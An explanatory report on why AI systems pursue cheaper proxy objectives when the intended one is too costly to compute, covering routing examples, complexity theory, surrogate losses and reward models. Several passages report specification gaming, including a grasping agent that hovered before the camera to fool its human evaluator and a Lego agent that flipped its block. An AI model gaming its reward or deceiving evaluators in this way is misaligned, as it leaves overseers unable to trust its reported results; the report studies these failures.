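# When an AI system's objective is too expensive to compute and it pursues a cheaper proxy at runtime

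## The intended objective, the proxy target and what the system actually does

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans a delivery round, ranks search results or answers a question must choose among many options. If its designers can express what makes one option better than another as a function that scores every outcome, they have an objective function, and in principle the system need only return the option with the highest score. In practice, the function may take too long to compute. A single score can require hours of an expert's attention, or there can be too many options for any computer to check before the answer is due. The system then pursues a proxy that is easier to compute, and what it delivers may differ from what the designers wanted.

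The intended objective, U, is a function that scores outcomes by how well they achieve what the designers want. The proxy target, Û (read "U-hat"), is a function that takes less computation to evaluate, and the system optimises it instead of U.

### Objectives in training and at runtime

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, describe an objective function as a mathematical expression of how well a model reaches a goal that people have set. Some objective functions count errors, so lower is better, while others count reward, so higher is better. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, uses reward. The choice makes no difference here, and this report treats higher values of U and Û as better. During training, a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to improve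 its score. Runtime, or inference time, is when the finished system is in use.

Proxies are used both in training and at runtime. Rudner and Toner point out that the most familiar training objectives are proxies. An image classifier learns to make as few mistakes as possible on a fixed set of labelled pictures, although its designers want it to classify any picture correctly. A language model learns to predict the next word, although its designers want sensible responses. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026) surveys diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Some methods change the model's parameters, and so its long-term behaviour. Others leave the parameters alone and steer the steps that generate a particular image at runtime. Both kinds of method use a proxy for the user's intent, built from prompts, choices and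 ratings. The stage matters because a calculation that a laboratory can run once may require too much computation when the system has to repeat it for every request.

Pursuing the intended objective involves both evaluation and search. Evaluation means scoring an outcome by U, which takes time, computation or human labour. Search means finding the best option once options can be scored, which takes computation. A courier's dispatcher can add up the driving time of any one route instantly, so the only difficulty is the number of routes. An office-cleaning robot with four mopping routines has little to search, but scoring each routine properly might take an afternoon.

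The cleaning robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Its intended objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do this for every training example, so the robot must rely on signals that are easier to get, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The robot might learn that asking a person "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed verdict well, and later that looking for dirt predicts it nearly as well with even less effort. Each simpler signal saves effort but introduces some error. For example, a check for visible dirt would miss a mess under the rug.

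A reward model is a more general device for the same purpose. It is a network trained to predict how people would rate an output, and its predictions are used in place of their ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which a user's feedback trains the reward model, which then supplies the scores an agent learns from. The paper justifies this scheme partly by the time that evaluation would otherwise take. A reinforcement-learning agent can take weeks of playing time to learn a single Atari game, and no user will rate every move.

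The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. Leike and colleagues note an exception: when the answer is a plain yes or no, judging it may be as hard as finding it. Asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. Still, judging can take a long time even when it is easier than doing the task, as the afternoon in the office shows, and hurried judges make mistakes that a reward model will learn. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

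### Goals that nobody can state, measure or compute in time

Expense is only one reason for using a proxy, and much of the literature is about the other two.

Sometimes designers do not or cannot state the whole goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block over. A better specification would have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget such conditions, even though they are simple to write down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, compares this problem to one in law, where lawyers routinely leave contracts incomplete because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to draft.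 *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models. A complete contract with a model would need a reward defined for every pair of input and output, which is infeasible. Even without that obstacle, translating human values into a reward function would remain a problem.

Other goals can be stated clearly, but no instrument can measure them. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the everyday examples of people who care about health but count steps, or care about education but record test scores. The legal comparison also applies here. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) notes that parties cannot write a contract around a state of the world that no one can observe or verify.

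Designers could state and measure some goals if they had enough time. Amodei and colleagues distinguish this problem from that of a wrong objective: the designer may know the correct function, or at least have a way of evaluating it, such as asking a person, but lack the resources to do so often. This report covers that problem and also the difficulty of search, where the designer may be able to score any single option quickly but still be unable to check them all.

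One way to tell the cases apart is to suppose that computation and labour were unlimited. The courier's problem would disappear, and with enough inspectors, so would the cleaning robot's. The Lego agent would still flip its block, only sooner, and a step counter would still record steps.

The test does not classify every case cleanly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* lists bounded rationality, people's limited capacity to think through every contingency, among the reasons contracts are incomplete. Designers with unlimited time would forget fewer conditions, so some of what seems impossible to state only needed more time than they had before the system existed. The cleaning robot's objective is also only partly stated, because there is no formula for the user's happiness, just a procedure for judging it. It still belongs with the goals that are impractical to compute constantly, because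 somebody can run the procedure occasionally and see how far the proxy differs from the objective. Nobody can run such a check for a goal that has never been stated. Amodei and colleagues propose combining a few calls to the true objective with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy.

The form of a proxy often shows why it was chosen. Neth distinguishes a proxy that uses only a subset of the features that matter, one that uses all of them in a simpler formula, and one that uses a different feature because it correlates with the real one. A designer who has trouble measuring some features will naturally use a subset. The simpler formula can come from ignorance, as when someone who does not know how to weigh two goods just adds them up. Yan and Cheng describe a similar case in image generation, where methods usually combine several quality scores with fixed weights although users' priorities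 change from one picture to the next. But a designer who knows the right formula may also drop half its terms because the machine is slow. The two designers' proxies look the same from the outside, but only the second designer can work out how much the missing terms matter.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguished three levels of specification, and many later writers have used the distinction. Rudner and Toner explain it with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps an expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for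 being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does when it runs.

The ideal specification corresponds to U and the design specification to Û. The revealed specification corresponds to what may be called the executed objective, the function that best describes what the running system selects for, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Rudner and Toner equate the revealed specification with observed behaviour. A stricter version infers an objective from that behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines this precisely as the "behavioral objective", the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique for reasoning backwards from actions to the reward they would maximise.

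Most discussion of the three levels concerns designers who failed to specify what they wanted. Rudner and Toner list several obstacles to a good design specification: goals that are hard to express in simple equations, goals that take many successive decisions to reach, and situations that no designer foresaw. Their list omits a shortage of computing time at runtime, which can also open a gap between any two adjacent levels. A designer who knows the ideal specification may deliberately write one that takes less computation. Or the designer may copy the ideal specification into the machine exactly, and the behaviour will still differ from it because the machine never finishes the calculation.

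An executed objective is worth stating only if it is simpler than a list of the system's actions and predicts what the system will do in cases nobody has seen. Hubinger and colleagues observe that arguably every system has a behavioural objective, including bricks and bottle caps. A bottle cap perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 for doing what the cap does and 0 for anything else, but this function is useless because it only restates the cap's behaviour.

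### A courier with three stops

A small example shows how much such descriptions leave unspecified. A courier starts at position 0 on a straight road and has to visit customers at +10, −11 and +32, measured in minutes of travel from the start. The courier doesn't have to return. The intended objective is to finish as early as possible. The three stops can be visited in six different orders.

| Order of visits | Minutes for each leg | Total |
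|---|---|---|
| +10, −11, +32 | 10, 21, 43 | 74 |
| +10, +32, −11 | 10, 22, 43 | 75 |
| −11, +10, +32 | 11, 21, 22 | 54 |
| −11, +32, +10 | 11, 43, 22 | 76 |
| +32, +10, −11 | 32, 22, 21 | 75 |
| +32, −11, +10 | 32, 43, 21 | 96 |

A courier who always drives to the nearest unvisited stop goes to +10 first, because it is one minute closer than −11. From there, −11 is 21 minutes away and +32 is 22, so the courier turns back to −11, then drives the whole length of the road to reach the last customer at +32. This route takes 74 minutes, while the best order takes 54.

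Checking six orders is easy, but with 20 stops there are 20! orders (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1), or about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some 77 years. On a single straight road, the system can skip this search by going to the nearer end first and then sweeping back to the other, which here gives 11 + 11 + 32 = 54. That method doesn't work on a network of city streets. Checking every order is the most naive method, though, and whether a cleverer one must also be slow is a question for complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the resources they need grow with their size. The rule "nearest stop next" needs at most 20 comparisons before each leg.

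The courier's objective may not be clear from its program. The program might repeatedly select the closest unvisited stop and send the courier there, without any reference to total driving time.

One can describe the program as exactly pursuing a target that is easy to compute. This target ranks routes by the length of their first leg, breaks ties by the second leg, and so on. By that standard, the route with legs of 10, 21 and 43 minutes is the best of the six, and the courier found it without error. One can equally well describe the program as a search for the shortest total time that looks only one leg ahead. Leaving ties aside, the two descriptions predict the same drive on every map, so we cannot choose between them by watching the courier.

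The two descriptions lead to different predictions about what more computing power would do. If the target is total time and the search is short, looking further ahead should help, though not necessarily at once. A courier who minimises the time for the next two legs still begins with +10 and −11, since those take 31 minutes together and every other opening pair takes at least 32. The total remains 74 minutes. Only a courier who looks at all three legs finds the route of 54 minutes. If the target is the nearest stop, extra computing power makes no difference, because the program already achieves its target perfectly. The sensible description therefore depends on what an engineer could alter. It makes sense to describe a program with an adjustable look-ahead as doing a short search, and one with the rule fixed in place as pursuing a target that is easier to compute.

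Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possibilities and picks those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned another approach, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a thing as having goals wherever doing so helps to predict it. By the mechanistic definition, the courier's program is an optimiser, and it optimises the length of the next leg. A printed table that listed where to drive next for every position and every set of remaining customers would produce the same drives, but it would not be an optimiser, because it does not search.

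The program and the table have the same executed objective. An executed objective describes behaviour and need not correspond to any line of code, so the term is useful for trained networks, which have only parameters to inspect. Some trained networks may plan internally towards a goal of their own. Hubinger and colleagues call this goal the mesa-objective, though "learned objective" is a plainer term. Saying that a network has a learned objective is a claim about its internals, which behavioural evidence alone cannot establish.

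### Splitting the loss in two

The courier lost 20 minutes. To say where such a loss comes from, let a* be the best option by the intended objective, â the best option by the proxy, and ã the option that the system actually returns. Then

U(a*) − U(ã) = [U(a*) − U(â)] + [U(â) − U(ã)].

The equation holds because the two U(â) terms cancel. The first bracket is the proxy shortfall, the intended value lost by taking the proxy's best option, â, instead of a*. It is never negative, because no option scores higher on U than a*. The second bracket is the search shortfall, the further change in intended value from not finding â. It can have either sign, because neither â nor ã is selected using U. A negative search shortfall is a gain, but it can at most cancel the proxy shortfall, because U(ã) cannot exceed U(a*).

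Here U is minus the driving time. If the courier's target is the nearest stop, then â and ã are the same route, and all 20 minutes of the loss are proxy shortfall. If the target is total time and the search is short, then â is the best route, and all 20 minutes are search shortfall. The total loss is the same under both descriptions, but the split between proxy and search shortfall differs, so an analyst has to state what they take Û to be before attributing the loss to either.

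Neth uses a model that shows how the search shortfall can turn negative. True value is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can be negative. True value is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, which gives 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the system maximises x alone, it ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. True value is then about 4.25, so the proxy shortfall is about 2.4.

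Now suppose that the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a value of 6, and that the machine runs out of time before it has changed anything. The search shortfall is 4.25 − 6 = −1.75, and the total loss is only 0.64, so the machine does much better than if it had maximised the proxy. If the world instead starts at x = 2 and y = 2, where the value is 4, maximising the proxy gains 0.25, and stopping early forfeits that gain. Neth uses this second kind of start to argue that maximising a proxy need not leave anyone worse off than before, despite what Goodhart's law (the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target) may suggest.

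Krakovna and colleagues also argue that, given a slightly wrong specification, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designer had in mind. This happens in machine translation, where a fuller search can produce worse sentences.

Two technical points affect how far one can trust the split. First, the proxy may have several best options, so an analysis needs a rule for ties. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. If going through the vase is no faster than going round it, both paths score the same on Û but very differently on U, and the size of the proxy shortfall depends on which path counts as â. Second, as Neth notes, decision theory normally fixes a utility function only up to a change of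 zero point and a positive change of scale. Changing the zero point leaves both brackets the same, and changing the scale multiplies both by the same factor. It therefore makes sense to say that search accounts for half of a loss, or that the search shortfall is negative, even where a loss of "three units of satisfaction" has no meaning.

Calculating the two bracketed terms also takes a lot of computation. The proxy shortfall requires a*, which the system lacked the compute to find, and both terms require a complete search using the proxy to find â. With three stops, the table above gives all the values needed. With 20 stops on city streets, the dispatcher knows how long the courier's route took but, without a better method than trying every order, cannot say how many of those minutes were wasted.

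## Why an objective can be too expensive to optimise

The courier with 20 stops cannot try every route, but complexity theory studies how much work the best possible method requires. Theorists express this work as a number of steps that depends on n, the size of the input. They count steps rather than seconds so that their results hold for computers of any speed.

### How the work grows

*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) uses a salad bar to explain why an objective can take too long to optimise. A customer could score each ingredient separately and take everything above a certain score, which requires checking each ingredient only once. However, sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may both score well alone and taste terrible together. If any combination may be better or worse than its parts suggest, the customer can be sure of the best salad only after considering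 every possible one. With n ingredients, there are 2^n − 1 possible salads. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years to consider at one per second.

Scoring ingredients separately takes polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Considering every salad takes exponential time, because each extra ingredient doubles the work. The number of orders in which to visit n places, n!, grows faster still. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the times are:

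| n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2^n steps | n! steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 microseconds | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 77 years |
| 40 | 1.6 microseconds | 64 microseconds | 18 minutes | 3 × 10^31 years |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 216 microseconds | 37 years | 3 × 10^65 years |

With 60 ingredients, the computation would take 37 years at this speed, since 2^60 is about 1.15 × 10^18. Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion years in both the preprint and the published article. It would take about 90 ingredients to reach tens of billions of years. A faster machine helps little when the work grows exponentially. A machine a thousand times faster can handle ten times as many items if the work grows as n³, but only ten more items if the work doubles with each one.

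Theorists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems with this property. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

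PSPACE is believed to be a larger class than NP. It contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete, and they are at least as hard as any problem in NP. No program can correctly solve every case of an undecidable problem, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is undecidable.

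### Combining actions into plans

Stenseke begins with an agent that judges actions by their outcomes and can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly reports the value of any outcome. Finding the best of n single actions takes n questions to the oracle. If the agent may perform up to two actions and their order matters, it needs n² questions. If it may perform any number of them, the number of questions grows exponentially with n, or factorially when order matters. Four actions make 15 combinations and 64 ordered plans, and ten make 1,023 combinations and 9,864,100 ordered plans.

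These counts assume that the agent performs each action at most once, that the world doesn't change while it thinks, and that the value of a plan has no pattern the agent could exploit. Such patterns can make the problem much easier. If tastes add up, the customer at the salad bar can go back to scoring ingredients one by one. If ingredients interact only in pairs, the problem is still NP-hard in general, but it can be solved in polynomial time when no pair clashes.

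More realistic planning problems allow an agent to repeat actions, and each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it. Tom Bylander proved in the 1990s that such planning is PSPACE-complete. It is hard partly because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle takes a few lines to describe, but with 30 discs the shortest solution has 1,073,741,823 moves. People usually break long plans into subgoals. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) attributes this habit to limited computation.

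### Predicting what an action will cause

Real agents have no oracle and must predict consequences themselves. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. A full table of probabilities for eight such variables has 255 independent entries. The network needs only 22, because most variables depend directly on only a few others.

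A Bayesian network can store probabilities compactly, but computing with them can still be slow. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing an exact probability in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the probability is also NP-hard.

Both proofs concern arbitrary networks, and some restricted networks are much easier to compute with. If the variables form a chain, each influencing only the next, a program can eliminate them one at a time in about nv² steps, where n is the number of variables and v is the number of values each can take. For 30 yes-or-no variables this comes to 120 steps, while listing every combination would take about a billion. Dagum and Luby later found a polynomial-time approximation for networks that contain no conditional probabilities close to 0, but a designer who worries about rare disasters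 may need those probabilities. Stenseke also points out that a network simple enough to compute with may not describe the world correctly.

### Acting on clues, and among other agents

An agent often doesn't know what state the world is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that receives only clues about the current state and chooses actions to maximise its reward over time. A complete plan has to cover every sequence of clues the agent might receive. With two possible clues per step, 30 steps produce about a billion sequences. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that planning over an unlimited number of steps is undecidable.

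The undecidability result assumes that the agent must find the exact optimum. Suppose that rewards range from zero to some maximum and that each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. Rewards after the hundredth step then make up less than 0.003 per cent of the greatest possible total. An agent willing to lose that much can ignore those later steps. The remaining problem is finite, but solving it may still take far too long.

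Other agents complicate planning because their actions depend on what they expect everyone else to do. In one extension of the POMDP, an agent considers several models of another agent, each of which contains models of the first agent, and so on to a fixed depth. With four models at each of four levels, it has 4^4 = 256 POMDPs to solve. However, the designer chooses the depth, and two levels would leave 16. Stenseke cites experiments in which people reasoned to an average depth of about 1.5, and simulations in which going deeper than two levels gave no notable advantage in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

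Game theorists avoid the regress by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has one, but finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, and Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2008 that even approximating it is hard. If players can act on linked signals, as drivers do at traffic lights, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time, but finding the best one is still usually NP-hard. All these results assume that the players know which game they are playing.

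A shortage of computation can also improve the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If two perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they betray each other in every round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that the players can sustain cooperation if their memories are too small to count the rounds.

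### Scores that need an expert or a long wait

So far, the agent could score any outcome as soon as it knew what the outcome was. Amodei and colleagues warn that when designers have a correct objective but lack the resources to evaluate it often, the system may extrapolate badly from the few scored cases. They suggest studying this through a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its attempts, while researchers judge it on all of them.

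Learning theory gives an idea of how many consultations a system needs. Suppose that a learner chooses among H candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. In the "probably approximately correct" framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, Stenseke gives the number of labelled examples as

n = (1/ε) ln(H/δ).

With that many examples, any rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the office-cleaning robot has a million candidate rules for telling a clean office from a dirty one. To get the error rate down to 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, it needs 20 × ln(10^8), or 369 inspected offices. At four hours each, the inspections would take 1,476 hours, or about 37 working weeks. A thousand times as many rules would add only 138 inspections, but halving the error rate would double the number needed.

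Collecting the labels is slow, even though none of this growth is exponential, because each label takes an afternoon of inspection that a faster computer doesn't shorten. The formula's guarantee also requires the inspected offices to be a random sample of those the robot will clean, so it no longer holds if the owner moves the robot to a hospital.

Some objectives take years to measure, however much money is available. A hospital that wants to choose treatments by five-year survival can hire more staff and follow more patients at once, but it still has to wait five years for the results. If it revises the treatment ten times and waits for the results each time, it needs fifty years. Anyone who must decide sooner has to use an earlier measurement, such as tumour size after six months.

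### Stenseke's three kinds of moral machine

Stenseke uses complexity results to examine whether a machine could follow each of three traditions in ethics. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, so a machine that follows it faces all the difficulties of planning and prediction described above.

Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, and many writers have assumed it requires less computation. Felix Lindner and colleagues found some support for this in 2020. By their measure, checking a plan against certain duties takes linear time, while checking it against utilitarianism, which demands the greatest total well-being, is PSPACE-complete. A rule such as "in situation X, do Y" takes a single step to apply. But the machine must recognise X reliably, and Y must be right in every instance of X. Someone has to establish both before the machine runs.

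An objective can be hard to optimise almost entirely because it is hard to evaluate. One example is the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you. An agent that checks its actions only against its own preferences has little to compute, but a judge who follows this method can never send anyone to prison. For two actions, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, Stenseke counts 80 billion steps to check the actions against everyone's preferences. This would take 80 seconds at a billion steps per second, but nobody has a list of what 8 billion people prefer.

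Virtue ethics concerns character, which people develop through experience, and Stenseke treats it as a learning problem. A trained machine may respond almost instantly, but its designers first have to collect examples and train it. Even when every example is labelled, finding a rule that fits the labels is NP-hard for some kinds of rule. Stenseke also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method has the same average error when all conceivable worlds are weighted equally, including worlds without patterns, where nothing can be learned. He accepts that learning methods can succeed by exploiting existing patterns, and notes that theorists have yet to explain why deep learning works as well as it does.

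Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", where a perfect machine is one that finds the exact optimum a theory prescribes. He rejects approximations in his analysis partly because someone would have to justify how far from the optimum is acceptable. If P ≠ NP, his conclusion holds for a machine that must find the optimum efficiently for problems of any size, but not for every machine in every setting, since one with four possible actions and reliable forecasts can compare all 64 plans. Stenseke also observes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered utility as a standard for judging acts rather than a procedure for choosing them, so a machine could do well by their standard without computing the optimum. His practical advice is to aim for the best that limited resources allow. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) starts from the same limits and proposes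 a formal framework for the computational demands that moral problems place on finite agents.

### From hardness to failure

If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves every case of it exactly. A system can still do well if the cases it meets are easier than the worst ones. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 William Cook and others found a trip through 85,900 points in a microchip layout and proved it was the shortest. For many NP-hard problems, the solving time grows steeply with only one feature of the input. Inference in a Bayesian network, for instance, is quick when the network's structure is close enough to a chain or a tree, even with many variables.

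Typical cases of a problem can also be hard. Modern cryptography depends on problems that a computer can generate at random and that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used problems of this kind to argue that learning algorithms cannot efficiently learn some fairly simple types of rule. A hardness proof alone is therefore not enough to predict how hard a system's task will be. The designer also needs to know which cases the system will meet.

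A system may also do well by settling for an answer close to the best, but whether this helps depends on the problem. Suppose each ingredient at the salad bar adds a fixed amount to the salad's taste, but the bowl holds only a certain weight. Finding the best salad is NP-hard, but a standard method gets within 1 per cent of it in polynomial time. Now suppose the bowl has no limit, but certain pairs of ingredients clash, and the customer wants as many ingredients as possible with no clashes. A theorem that David Zuckerman published in 2007 implies that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even 1 per cent of the largest possible number of ingredients.

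Stenseke describes a similar case in which a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and the children misbehave when nobody is watching. The general form of this problem, the "restless bandit", is PSPACE-hard even if everything is predictable. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that telling whether the best achievable reward is more than zero is equally hard. This rules out any efficient method that guarantees a fixed share of the best reward, because such a method would also reveal whether that reward is more than zero. The problem becomes easier, and methods with guarantees exist, if the limit on babysitters has to hold only on average over time.

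A guarantee of this kind also requires a meaningful zero, which utility scales usually lack. If the best option has a value of 100 and the system finds one worth 50, it achieves half of what was possible. With 1,000 added to every value, the same choice achieves 1,050 out of 1,100, or 95 per cent. So "within 5 per cent of the optimum" is informative about driving time or lives saved, but not about utility.

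### Can anyone verify that a system is safe?

Similar questions arise about *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which tries to derive limits on AI safety from complexity theory. Yao assumes that a system counts as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input, and that the system is flexible enough to implement any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs. He claims that verifying safety is then coNP-complete, and that for powerful systems the check could take longer than the age of the universe. In coNP problems, a "no" answer is easy to confirm. Here, a single harmful input shows that a system is unsafe.

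Under these assumptions, the claim about verification is plausible. Determining whether an arbitrary logic circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, and certifying that it never does is coNP-complete. But this is a worst-case result about arbitrary systems. Engineers can build a system in a form that is easier to check, although Yao argues that this limits its capability.

Yao also claims that the result still holds when some error is acceptable, which would make it much more relevant in practice, but one of his definitions doesn't support this. He defines a system as "ε-robustly safe" if its outputs avoid catastrophe for every input and for every other input within a distance ε of it. Since this already covers every input, the condition is the same as perfect safety for any positive ε.

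His other definition measures the share of inputs on which the system behaves unsafely. Computing that share exactly may be very hard, but testers can estimate it by sampling. If n random tests produce no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tests, while the one-in-a-billion rate that Yao considers necessary would take about 3 billion. That many tests might be feasible if the checks are automatic, but not if each one requires an hour of expert time. Sampling also gives little protection against a user who deliberately searches for harmful inputs, because the worst case is then what matters.

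Yao argues more broadly that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". He reasons that designers use machine learning because they cannot list every rule, but that teaching a rule requires examples covering all its contexts, and producing those examples would require the full list. The office-cleaning robot is a counterexample to the general argument, because its 369 inspections were enough to select an approximately correct rule from a million candidates, however many offices there are. They would not be enough to guarantee a rule that is never wrong, so the argument applies at most to systems that must make no errors.

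## Cheaper targets used in training

A learning algorithm may score millions of outputs during training. If a person needed one minute for each score, a million of them would take almost two years of nonstop work. Designers therefore train on substitutes that a computer can evaluate quickly. Some have a proven mathematical link to the intended objective, and others come with almost no guarantee.

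### Smooth losses in place of counted mistakes

An image classifier is supposed to make as few mistakes as possible, but its training algorithm rarely works by counting them. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. For each input x, the classifier calculates a score f(x) and picks the class that matches the score's sign. The product m = y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right. The loss that counts mistakes is

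zero-one loss = 1 if m ≤ 0, and 0 if m > 0.

A classifier's error rate is the average of its zero-one loss, which is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct decision. A computer can evaluate this loss instantly, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the parameters that minimize it. Training algorithms adjust the parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a slight adjustment usually changes no decision, so the number of mistakes doesn't indicate which direction to take. Even for simple linear rules, finding the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a given set of examples is NP-hard.

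Designers instead minimise a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly with the margin. A common choice is

logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

The logistic loss falls with every increase in the margin, from 2.13 at a margin of −2 to 0.69 at zero and 0.13 at +2. It is also convex (its graph curves upwards everywhere), so for a linear rule, an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

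Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe worked out in 2006 when minimising a surrogate also minimises the error rate. If a share η of the examples with a given input belong to class +1, the best decision for that input is +1 when η is above one half and −1 when it is below. A surrogate is "classification-calibrated" if, for every η other than one half, no score that leads to the wrong decision can bring the expected loss down to its minimum. A convex surrogate is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at m = 0 and its slope there is negative. The logistic loss is calibrated because its slope at m = 0 is −1/2.

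Their theorem also limits how much error can remain. For the logistic loss, it implies

excess error rate ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss),

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any classifier could reach. If the excess logistic loss is 0.02, the error rate may still be up to 20 percentage points above the best possible. Reducing the excess loss to 0.0002 brings the limit down to 2 points. At zero, the proxy shortfall disappears.

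The words "any classifier" matter because a real classifier can represent only some rules. Suppose a spam filter multiplies the number of links in a message by a weight, w, and accepts the message if the result is positive. Ninety per cent of messages are legitimate and contain one link, and the rest are spam and contain twenty. Any positive weight accepts everything, so the filter is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Any negative weight rejects everything and is wrong 90 per cent of the time. Yet the logistic loss is lowest at about w = −0.06, because a positive weight gives spam scores twenty times as large as those of legitimate mail, and the loss is high for large mistakes. A filter with an adjustable threshold could classify every message correctly.

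Large neural networks can represent far more rules, which makes this failure less likely. But the theorem doesn't cover mislabelled examples or kinds of input that are missing from the training data.

### Reward models in place of human judgement

No formula counts the mistakes in an essay or a piece of advice, so designers use a reward model trained on people's judgements. People find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten, and developers usually ask them which of two answers is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the standard formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

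P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the logistic loss again, with the winner's score minus the loser's as the margin.

If people make enough choices and those choices follow the formula, the fitted model recovers the differences in score between the kinds of answers they compared. But real choices may not follow the formula. For example, people might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

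The reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those in its training data, because the training loss doesn't depend on how it scores them. Suppose that in every pair people compared, the more accurate answer was also the longer one. A reward model that counts words would then predict their choices as well as one that checks facts, and no one could tell from the comparisons which of the two training had produced. The difference would appear only when a system trained on the word count produced long answers full of errors. More comparisons would help, but they can cover only a tiny share of possible outputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 words.

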